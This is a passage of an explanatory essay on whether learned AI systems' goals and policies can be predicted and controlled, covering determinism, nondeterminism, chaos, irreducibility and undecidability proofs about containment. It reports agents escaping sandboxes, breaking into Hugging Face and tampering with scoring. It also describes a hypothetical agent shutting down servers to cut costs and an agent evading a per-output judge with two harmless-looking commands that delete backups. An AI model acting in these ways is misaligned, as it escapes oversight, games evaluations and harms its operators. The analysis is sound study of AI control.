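# Can the Goals and Policies of Learned AI Systems Be Predicted and Controlled?

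## Learned systems and the argument that arithmetic can be controlled

A learned AI system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers that an automatic procedure has adjusted, rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers have all of these numbers and can record every calculation the program makes, but they often cannot predict what the system will do in an untested situation, or say what it is aiming at when it does something odd. Engineers, philosophers and investors disagree about whether this can change. Some think these systems can be controlled because they consist of arithmetic, and others think control is impossible in principle. Many researchers treat it as a matter of degree that only experiments can settle.

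### The machinery

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each model has its own vocabulary of tokens, as *Struggles and Sparks* (Marbach, 2026) explains. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these through the layers of a neural network. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple operation, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

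The stored numbers are the weights, or parameters. Large models have billions or even trillions of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. The intermediate numbers that the network computes while processing one input are its activations. For example, given the inputs 3 and 1, a unit with weights 0.5 and −2 computes 0.5 × 3 − 2 × 1 = −0.5, which becomes an activation of zero because it is negative. With the same weights, the inputs 3 and 0 give an activation of 1.5.

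One trip from input to output is a forward pass. At the end of it the network assigns a score z to every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The operator chooses the temperature, T. Suppose the text so far is "The kettle is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens: "boiling" with a score of 2, "empty" with 1 and "on" with 0.1. At T = 1 their probabilities are 66%, 24% and 10%. At T = 0.5 the probability of "boiling" rises to 86%. The program then samples, which means it draws one token at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs another forward pass on the longer text, so a reply of a hundred tokens takes a hundred passes.

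Nobody knows how to choose good weights in advance. Developers start with random ones, as Quanta Magazine describes, and give the network an enormous amount of text and one simple task, to predict the next word. After each attempt an algorithm nudges the weights so that the correct word becomes slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times. The algorithm is gradient descent. It measures the error with a quantity called the loss, here L = −log p(correct token), works out for every weight how a tiny change would alter the loss, and moves all the weights a small step downhill:

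w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

Here ∇L collects those sensitivities and η sets the size of the step. If the actual next word was "boiling", a step that raises its probability from 66% to 70% lowers the loss from 0.42 to 0.36.

Later rounds of training usually score the model on something other than predicting the correct word, such as a person's rating of its answer or whether its code passes tests. Either way, training selects weights by their score, and nobody writes down the behaviour that produces a good one. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared the work to growing a tomato, because a gardener can water the plant and weed around it without any idea how it works.

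### From text to action

A model on its own only produces tokens. To turn it into an agent, developers write an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop. The program puts a task into the prompt and runs the model. If the output contains a request in an agreed format, such as to open a web page or execute some code, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. In The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine*, software engineering researcher Karthik Vaidhyanathan explains that a model that can generate code can also generate a call to a function that performs an action. Stored text from earlier sessions serves as memory and lets the agent continue where it left off. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) explains that many recent models also write long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and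 that this text is fed back in as input.

A system's policy is the rule by which it turns what it observes into actions or outputs. In a hand-written program, the policy may be explicit in the source code. In a language-model agent, the policy is jointly determined by the weights, the sampling settings and the code that runs the model in a loop, and nobody has written it out. A record of what a system has done covers only a small part of its policy, because the policy determines the probability of every action on every input, including inputs the system has not yet received.

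People use "goal" loosely for several parts of this arrangement. The training objective is the quantity that training adjusts the weights to improve. The instruction is text in the prompt. The trained system's aim is the outcome its behaviour is directed at, though philosophers dispute what makes a claim about such an aim true. In Vaidhyanathan's example, an agent is instructed to cut the cost of a company's computing infrastructure and finds that shutting down certain systems would do it. An agent directed at the lowest possible bill shuts them down, while an agent directed at the user's approval asks first. The two agents have different aims even though they have the same instruction and may have had the same training objective, and they may have acted identically on a thousand routine requests.

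### The argument from determinism

There is a short argument that all of this must be controllable. Its steps usually go unstated, so it is worth setting them out.

1. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function. The same weights and the same input give the same output.
2. We can inspect every number in it and set any of them to any value we like.
3. What we can inspect and set, we can predict and control.
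4. So we can control what the network does, including any goals it has.

Premise 1 is close to true. Sampling introduces chance, but an operator can make the choice of tokens repeatable by always taking the top-scoring token or reusing the same random numbers. The small variations that hardware adds are a separate matter. The premise doesn't establish how much having a fixed function helps anyone predict its outputs.

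Premise 2 is true for anyone who has the weights, but not for a customer who uses the model over the internet. It is a claim about numbers, and it doesn't establish that anyone can find a goal or a plan among them.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and most of the open questions are about it. One is whether the proofs that no general procedure can verify certain properties of arbitrary programs apply to actual networks. Others are whether describing a model in terms of goals supports reliable predictions, and whether a record of its behaviour is enough to identify which of several candidate goals it has. Two more are whether tests reveal what a policy does in untested situations, and whether changes to weights or activations change a model's goals lastingly. The conclusion also tacitly assumes that there is a fact about what goals a model has.

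Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose offered a serious defence of something like premise 3 in their essay "AI is easy to control". According to a critique of the essay, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023), they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They argue that a neural network is a "white box". If we could observe and modify everything in a human brain, an optimisation algorithm could calculate which modifications would produce the behaviour we wanted. Developers already have this access to neural networks, and gradient descent is the algorithm. On this view, nobody has to understand the weights to control what they do.

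This is a better argument than the bare syllogism because it includes a method of control. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* grants that access to the weights is a reason for hope, but replies that there is a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding what goes on in them, and that the research that would make use of this access is slow. Pope and Belrose could answer that their method never required understanding. A more awkward problem for them is that gradient descent responds only to differences in score. If an agent that wants the low bill and an agent that wants approval behave alike on everything in the training set, the score will be the same for both, even if developers have full access to the weights. Developers can add cases where the two agents would behave differently, but they have to think of those cases first.

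### The dispute over "just math"

Versions of this dispute are older than language models. In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that machines that learn may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers (Wiener 1960, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*). Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program that learned from play, disagreed in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules that the programmer specified.

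Samuel was right that the behaviour comes from what people put into the machine. People supply the data, training code and random starting values that determine a trained model's weights. But they can do so without knowing what they have made. The "rules specified by the programmer" now include gradient descent, which may produce behaviour the programmer did not foresee and would not accept.

The best-known recent statement of Samuel's side is *Why AI Will Save the World*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). He writes that AI is a computer program like any other, "math – code – computers", which people build, own and control. He calls the idea that it might decide to kill anyone a category error, because evolution never primed it for a struggle to survive. He argues that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

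Andreessen's essay claims that models have no goals and that people control AI. If the first claim is true, nobody has to worry about controlling models' goals, but the question of whether their policies can be controlled remains. A system without goals can still do harm, as a toaster does when it starts a fire. The second claim matters more, and the essay supports it with the weak evidence that people build and own AI. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, annotating the essay, noticed that it also promises AI tutors that are "infinitely patient" and "infinitely compassionate". Anyone willing to predict that models will behave this way has accepted that it is reasonable to make predictions about their dispositions, including bad ones.

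Andreessen also asks his opponents what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know they were nearing a danger zone. These are good questions, and they apply equally to the claim that people are in control.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would kill everyone, respond to the slogan that AIs are "just math" in *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, on the book's companion site, If Anyone Builds It. They compare the slogan to saying that humans are "just biochemistry". An AI is a physical machine whose operations mathematics describes, and its outputs can affect the world as a person's can. Ones and zeros can encode a picture of flowers in sunlight without the picture being about numbers. It is a fallacy of composition to infer that a thing made of arithmetic can only do arithmetical things. They add that nobody knows how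 the parts produce the behaviour, but they do not claim that this knowledge is unobtainable.

The comparison with biochemistry seems to me to refute the inference from "made of math" to "has no goals", though that inference was never more than a slogan. But the comparison establishes less than its tone suggests. A pocket calculator is also just math, and people control calculators very well. The comparison removes a bad reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that models have goals or that attempts to control them will fail.

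Andreessen's firm went further and told governments that the problem of opaque models had been solved. If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* reports that the firm told the UK Parliament that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and made a similar claim in a briefing to the US President. Neel Nanda, who runs a team at Google DeepMind that studies the insides of models, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. Yudkowsky and Soares, who give this account, oppose the firm's views, but Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later conceded that the claim wasn't true.

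In 2026 the argument began to draw on actual incidents. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI set several agents to work on cybersecurity tasks in separate closed environments. Some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The agents found ways to communicate, divided up the work, reached the wider internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. Some also tried to interfere with the scoring.

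Several writers deny that this was AI "going rogue", but their reasons conflict. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that AI cannot take independent actions at all. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, describe language models as "plot extenders" that continue whatever the context has set in motion and cannot question a plan or own it. In Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem*, a technology-law scholar blames developers for failing to specify limits, arguing that software without limits will try every option to achieve its goal. This last view assumes that the software has a goal, which Andreessen denies. It also assumes premise 3, that a learned system will keep to the limits its developers specify.

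Other researchers treat the matter as open. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised in The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), finds early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control, and calls the risk unusually ambiguous. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more alarmed. He warned in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards. Wattenberg says only that progress in understanding models is possible and that the field is well ahead of where it was five years ago.

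### Repeating, explaining, predicting, controlling

Much of the argument's appeal comes from treating four different achievements as one. An example helps to separate them. In late 2024, many language models answered 9.11 when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how Transluce, a research lab, investigated this mistake in a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct.

Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the same random numbers can easily repeat the mistake without understanding it.

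Explaining this error took months of research. The Transluce team had collected statistics on which sentences most strongly activated each position in the network, and had trained another model to summarise them in English. When the model answered incorrectly, the summaries linked some of the strongest activations to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the team suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly, which is good evidence that the activations contributed to the error.

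Predicting a new run is harder still. The explanation suggests that the model will also get 3.9 and 3.11 wrong, but someone has to check. No one can check every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 prompts of only twenty tokens. Even people who fully understand a system's parts may be unable to predict its next action, though they can sometimes predict its goal. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could have given the exact meaning of every number in it. They could not have predicted its next move without running it or doing equivalent work, but they could say with confidence that its moves would be directed at winning.

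Controlling a system means reliably bringing it to a chosen behaviour and keeping it there, on untried inputs as well as familiar ones. Suppressing some activations fixed the model's answer to one question, but finding out whether the same fix damages its answers about calendars takes more runs. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers with strong evidence that one part of a model stores a concept can sometimes alter the model's knowledge of it by editing a different part. It also reports that when researchers switch off a component, other components sometimes change their behaviour and take over its function, so the behaviour can persist even when a researcher has set a number exactly as intended.

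## Determinism, repeatability and predictability

The argument from determinism begins with a fixed function, but a system can be deterministic without being repeatable, and repeatable without being predictable.

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) defines a deterministic system as one whose current state uniquely determines its future. A system is repeatable for a particular person if that person can recreate the conditions of an earlier run and get the same output. It is predictable if someone can state the output, or some feature of it, to a given accuracy before the system produces it. Determinism depends only on the system, but repeatability and predictability also depend on what a person knows and can set.

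An electronic slot machine might use a fixed formula to compute its symbols from the exact microsecond at which the player presses the button. The machine is deterministic, but players cannot repeat a win because they cannot time a press to the microsecond. An engineer who enters the recorded time of a win can repeat it as often as she likes. But if the formula scrambles its input thoroughly, she cannot predict the symbols for a new time without running the formula.

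Predictability doesn't require determinism either. Nobody can reliably predict a single toss of a fair coin, but 1,000 tosses give between 469 and 531 heads about 95% of the time. Being able to predict something also doesn't mean being able to control it, since astronomers can forecast eclipses centuries ahead but can't change when they happen.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

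By convention, a temperature of zero means the program always takes the top-scoring token. Yet commercial models give different answers to the same prompt at this setting.

The trouble begins with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1230, it rounds 1234 to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 = 1238, which it rounds to 1240. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gave a more extreme example, in which eight numbers whose true sum is zero produced 102 different totals when a program added them in random orders.

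A machine that always adds in the same order always gets the same result, so rounding alone doesn't explain the differences. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that a typical forward pass has no step that adds numbers in whatever order the parallel cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish. Many engineers had thought such steps caused the differences. On a GPU, a thousand repetitions of one matrix multiplication agree to the last bit.

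The lab traced the differences to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and its fastest routines split up their sums differently for large and small batches. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The server is deterministic given the full set of requests, but no single customer can recreate that set.

To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies agreed for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Although the full text was not repeatable, an observer could have predicted the birth date every time.

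The lab then rewrote the three kinds of operation that add up long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical. The change made the system slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that a second widely used program for running models adopted the method, with most slowdowns between 25% and 45%.

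More precise arithmetic also makes output more repeatable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared temperature-zero output across twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The results were almost perfectly reproducible with 32-bit numbers but varied markedly with a common 16-bit format.

This kind of nondeterminism is therefore an engineering choice, and many operators still accept it in exchange for speed. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that temperature-zero outputs can differ enough between runs to invalidate a benchmark evaluation, and that researchers routinely assume these outputs are reproducible.

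### How a small error grows

Perfect repeatability would not guarantee predictability. For example, suppose a rule repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, the sequence runs 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943, 0.0225. The rule involves no randomness, and anyone with a calculator can reproduce the sequence.

Now suppose the starting value is slightly wrong. One step multiplies a small error by about 4(1 − 2x). At x = 0.3 this factor is 1.6, so the error grows, and at x = 0.5376 it is about −0.3, so the error shrinks. A change of variable gives the average. Write x = sin²θ. Then

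4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ)

Each step doubles the angle θ and any error in it. An error of 10^-16, roughly the limit of standard 64-bit arithmetic, becomes 10^-16 × 2^n after n steps. It reaches 1, the width of the whole range, when n = 16 × log₂10, or about 53. Measuring the starting value to 32 digits instead of 16 extends the forecast only to about 106 steps.

This map is chaotic. Jaca and colleagues define a chaotic system as one in which a tiny difference δ grows to roughly δe^(λt) after time t, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. For this map, λ is the natural logarithm of 2. Some facts about the map are still easy to predict. For example, from almost any starting value, about a third of the numbers in a long sequence lie below 0.25.

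### Small differences in language models and agents

A language model differs from the map because it selects a token at every step. If "boiling" has a score of 2 and "empty" has a score of 1, a rounding error of a millionth doesn't change which one a temperature-zero program picks. The error matters only when two tokens are almost tied for the highest score.

Jaca and colleagues made tiny changes to the numbers that encode the prompt for a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, then compared the resulting texts at temperature zero. The two runs typically chose the same tokens at first, and the difference between their activations sometimes shrank. Then one token differed and the texts quickly diverged. They regard this as a signature of chaos. But smooth exponential curves fitted the sudden jumps poorly, so they also counted how many tokens passed before the first difference.

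Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, found a similar pattern in two larger models. When they changed the input in tiny steps, most steps had no effect and a few caused large jumps. They also chose an input where the top two tokens were nearly tied and varied it by no more than 10^-8 in each direction. The winning token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring points. Because they chose a near-tie on purpose, this figure doesn't estimate how often rounding changes an ordinary answer.

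Even chaotic activations can produce predictable text. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026), a small model ran in a modified loop that fed back a blend of tokens instead of a single chosen one. Tiny differences in its internal state grew by about 10% per step, yet the most probable tokens kept repeating the same seven-token cycle.

Agents have more ways to turn a small difference into a large one, because a change of wording can lead to a different command, whose result becomes part of the next input. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested twelve set-ups of coding agents, running each ten times on 500 software repair tasks, for 60,000 runs in total. Half the runs were at temperature zero. For the model DeepSWE-preview, in one of the two agent programs they tested, the median pair of runs first differed at the 5th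 token with normal sampling and at the 56th at temperature zero.

In one task involving the web framework Django, two temperature-zero runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one proposed to "search for the Paginator class" and the other to "check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and inserted its patch in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

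Such forks affected individual tasks much more than overall scores. With normal sampling and the other agent program, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but 15.5% in all five. Each set-up's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to diverge more, but they didn't measure how divergence grows with length.

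Two other studies give some reason to doubt that errors grow without limit. In *World Model Science*, Song and Cai (2026) compared the state of a task implied by an agent's actions with the true state, in settings such as puzzles, customer service and document retrieval. Errors came in clusters, which could be larger in longer tasks but remained bounded. Bounded errors don't by themselves make a system predictable, since an error in the chaotic map can never exceed 1 either. The statistics of the clusters are more useful for prediction, because they stayed similar when the researchers reworded, renamed or reordered parts of the task. Predicting which particular run would fail was harder. In the retail customer-service tasks, ranking runs by early warning signs placed a run that later failed above a successful one only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

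*Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) tested a much bigger change than rounding. It ran the same model inside different agent programs and measured how far the model's reported beliefs about the task differed. Between a plain program and a more structured one, the distance was 0.404 after one step, 0.494 after eight and 0.479 after twenty. The distance didn't grow steadily for any pair of programs, but it was large from the start, and some of its components had little room to grow because they were already near the maximum.

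The evidence so far suggests that early divergences sometimes change the outcome. It doesn't establish that differences double steadily, as they do in the map, where prediction fails after 53 steps.

### Whether prediction has a shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, described a different obstacle, which he called computational irreducibility. For some processes, the only way to find the state after n steps may be to carry out all n steps. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) recounts his conjecture that in most cases there is no shortcut. He studied the idea mainly in cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all update by one simple rule.

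Irreducibility is separate from chaos. The map above is chaotic, but because each step doubles the angle, the value after n steps is sin²(2^n θ), which can be calculated without working out the steps in between. The formula is useless for long forecasts only because the starting angle must be known so precisely. With an irreducible process, there is no quicker method than running it, even if the starting state is known exactly.

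The concept is hard to define. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that "there is no formula" has no precise meaning until someone specifies which operations the formula may use. A strict reading of the definition would also exclude any process whose result could be reached by a slightly different series of n steps. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) therefore requires only that any calculation follow approximately the same path, and cites earlier work in which irreducibility seemed to depend on how one represents the problem. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) adds that Wolfram doesn't seem to decide whether shortcuts don't exist or are merely unknown.

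It isn't obvious that any of this applies to a trained network. A single forward pass goes through between 6 and about 100 layers (Farid, 2026, *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*), so there is no long series of steps to skip. It is more likely to apply to generating a long answer, which takes thousands of passes, each of which depends on the tokens chosen before it. Wolfram's conjecture is about what is usual among processes in general, so it can't settle the case of a particular model.

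At least one feature of generated text can be predicted without thousands of random samples. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, and Farid compares this to a particle trapped in a well, which random motion occasionally frees. If the repeated token's score exceeds the next-highest score by Δ, the chance of escape at each step is roughly exp(−Δ/T), where T is the temperature. With Δ = 5, the chance is about 1 in 150 at T = 1 and 1 in 22,000 at T = 0.5. As the loop continues, Δ grows and then levels off. Escapes in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of small models, followed this formula. One run at temperature zero therefore provides the scores needed to calculate the chance of escape.

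Repetition is about the simplest behaviour a model can have, so this result is limited. It does mean that even if the exact text is irreducible, the features people care about may not be. But nobody has a comparable formula for predicting whether an agent will shut down a company's servers.

Developers who have no formula for predicting a system's output can still predict it by running a copy. If the copy has the same weights and prompt, and the arithmetic is repeatable, its output will match the original's exactly. For example, an operator can let a copy choose an action in a closed environment and inspect the choice before allowing the original to proceed.

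However, running the copy predicts the agent's behavior only on inputs that the operator already has. An agent's future inputs include web pages that nobody has written yet, replies from people, and the results of its own earlier actions. If the date or an error message in the test environment differs from the real one, the copy receives a different input. More runs test more inputs, but a claim such as "this agent never deletes backups" applies to every possible input. Whether a general procedure could verify such claims is a question about undecidability, which is separate from how long a run takes.

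### One recipe, several models

Training can also be repeatable without being predictable. Before a training run, developers pick a number, the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. With the same seed and repeatable arithmetic, they could reproduce the model, but a different seed gives a different model, and they usually have no reason to prefer one seed to another.

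Models trained with different seeds can get similar scores and still behave differently. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five models of 300 million parameters with different seeds, and the standard deviation of their loss was only about 0.008. But two models that each answer 90% of a test correctly can disagree on as many as 20% of the questions, if they get different questions wrong. Their scores also don't limit how much they can disagree on inputs unlike those in the test.

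Alexander D'Amour and colleagues drew attention to this problem in 2020, calling it underspecification because a training recipe and its test scores may not determine a single model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) summarises findings by them and others that models differing only in their seed reached nearly equal accuracy but disagreed on individual predictions, generalised differently to unfamiliar kinds of input, and varied on measures of bias.

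More recent work on language models finds a good deal of stability. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, ran 45 new training runs, nine seeds for each of five small model sizes. Training was highly consistent across most runs, with some outliers. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports very similar large-scale internal structure in four models trained from different seeds.

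In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models diverged sharply at one stage of training, and only the larger ones later became more similar again. The models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, which fits the idea that seeds matter most where the training data constrain a model least.

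A training method's effect can be stable across random seeds on one measure but not on another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a new training method on 3-billion-parameter models with three seeds. The main benefit persisted across seeds, but exact text retrieval improved with two seeds and worsened with the third.

These studies measured losses, probabilities and test performance, so they don't establish whether seeds change what a model aims at. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, none of the earlier seed studies it reviews included a model trained to refuse requests. The evidence doesn't rule out, or make likely, that two seeds of the same training recipe could produce one agent that aims for the lowest possible bill and another that aims for the user's approval.

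### Which premise fails

Premise 1, that the network is a fixed function, still holds. Operators can make it true in practice if they accept slower service. If they don't, the function has other people's requests as an extra input. Nothing in this section contradicts premise 2, that people with the weights can inspect and set every number.

Premise 3, that we can predict and control whatever we can inspect and set, is not true in general. A developer may know every weight in a network and still be unable to say what it will do with an input that nobody has seen. The premise is true in the narrower sense that anyone who can rerun a network exactly can predict its output on an input they already have.

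A system that can't be predicted far ahead can still be controllable, as the chaotic map shows. If x is exactly 0.75, it stays there, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. A small error roughly doubles at the next step, but someone who checks x after every step can keep it near 0.75 indefinitely with tiny corrections. This requires no long-range forecast, only a way to measure how far x has moved from 0.75 and a way to adjust it.

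For language models, it is harder to know what to measure and how to intervene. Farid tested three automatic controllers that were meant to free GPT-2 from repetition loops. They removed the exact loops, but none produced more coherent text than sampling at the best fixed temperature. The controllers adjusted the randomness of sampling and left the repeated text that sustained the loops in the context. For goals, developers also disagree about what to measure.

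## What proofs of unverifiability establish

The claim "this agent never deletes backups" applies to more inputs than anyone can test. A mathematical proof might cover all of them, just as the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even covers every such pair. Several writers argue that such proofs are mathematically impossible for advanced AI, and most of them rely on a theorem the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

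### Rice's theorem

Rice built on the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a program will eventually stop on a particular input or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Then a programmer could write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". If someone runs D on its own text, H's output about D is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

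Rice's theorem extends this to nearly every question about what programs do. If a property depends only on which outputs a program produces for which inputs, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly determine for every program whether that program has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines, which are easy to check.

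The proof shows that a perfect checker would solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever deletes the backups. To find out whether some program M stops on input w, we could write a new program that runs M on w in a sealed-off space, where M can't touch the backups, and then deletes them. The new program deletes the backups if and only if M stops on w, so the checker's answer would tell us whether M stops, for any M and w. The same argument works for any other property if we replace the deletion with some behaviour chosen so that either it or "never output anything" has the property, but not both.

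### From arbitrary programs to dangerous machines

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use the same construction with harm to humans in place of deleted backups. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Since no algorithm can predict harm for every program and input, they conclude that containment is incomputable. In practice, according to the paper, people would have to accept, at best, an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, is stronger than that supports.

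Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge pointed out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular programs. For example, anyone can predict what a program will do if it just prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

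This is correct, but a particular program can still be hard to verify. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and delete the backups if it finds one. Mathematicians don't know whether such a number exists, so nobody can currently prove this short program safe. But large families of programs can turn out to be solvable. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the halting question for every Turing machine with five states and two symbols that starts on a blank tape. There are nearly 17 trillion of these machines, and each one either stops within 47,176,870 steps or never stops.

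Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the objection about particular programs. They assume that a superintelligence can run any program it receives as input, so the harm question is undecidable even for that single machine. CSER answers that designers could build a capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That answer looks weaker now that developers routinely let agents write and run their own code.

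A better answer comes from the definition of containment, which requires the controller to allow every harmless action. The proof does not rule out a stricter controller that blocks all the harmful actions and some harmless ones too. An operating system can stop every program after ten seconds and deny it access to the backup disk, without determining what the program would have done. This only helps if the restrictions work, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had started in closed environments. But an operating system is a particular program, and CSER notes that researchers have formally verified one. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, as in train scheduling, while a superintelligence would have the state of the world as its input. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could verify the whole AI, but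 it is less of a problem for verifying the disk permissions, which can stay the same whatever input the AI receives.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the use of Rice's theorem. He develops a formal theory of traits such as being contained or moral, and finds that the theorem cannot in general be used to determine whether an arbitrary machine has them. Rice's theorem also doesn't apply directly to goals if having a goal depends partly on what happens inside a system, rather than on its outputs alone. Whether a system has a given goal might still be undecidable for some other reason.

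Other impossibility arguments rely on too strict a definition of control. Sawsan Haider defines complete control as full predictability together with total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it is unattainable. That may well be true, but control doesn't require full predictability, as the chaotic map shows.

### Networks that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem but conclude that some AI systems can still be verified. They assume a judge, a program that takes an input and the AI's output and returns true or false. No algorithm can decide for every AI program whether its outputs would always pass. But a neural network of fixed size performs a fixed number of operations, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, a verifier can run it on all 2^L inputs and apply the judge to each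 output.

Checking every prompt is infeasible for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10^5)^1000, or 10^5000, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Melo and colleagues give 2^80 steps, about 10^24, as an example of a tractable computation. Even if an entire forward pass counted as one step, that would be enough to check every four-token prompt (10^20) but not every five-token prompt (10^25). Checking whole regions of inputs on which the network behaves linearly can be quicker, but the number of regions can also grow exponentially with the size of the network.

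Melo and colleagues prefer to build systems from components with a proven property, combined only by operations that preserve it. For example, if a network's output should be a probability, a final step can clip it to between 0 and 1, which guarantees that it stays in that range whatever the network's weights are. They propose doing the same for alignment by running the judge on every output and replacing any output it rejects with a fixed one that it accepts. The combined system then always passes the judge, whatever the network has learned.

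This proof is valid and requires no understanding of the network, but it guarantees only that outputs pass the judge's check. A judge that rejects deletion commands would miss a script that fills the disk until the backup software discards its oldest copies. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice and that the replacement outputs may make the system less accurate.

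An open-ended agent loop brings back the original problem, because operators cap the length of each reply but nothing guarantees that the loop around the model will halt. A judge that examines one output at a time can also miss a harmful sequence. For example, an agent might schedule a nightly job to empty a folder called "old", then rename the backup folder "old" a week later. Each command may look harmless by itself, but together they would delete the backups.

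Melo and colleagues propose restoring decidability with a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. The number of cases is then finite but even larger than before, because the inputs include everything the environment might return. If an agent makes 50 calls and each can return any of 10^5000 texts, there are 10^250,000 possible histories. The counter also doesn't limit what the agent does before it stops. Melo and colleagues point out that an agent can be misaligned even when the question of its alignment is decidable.

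### Systems that change themselves

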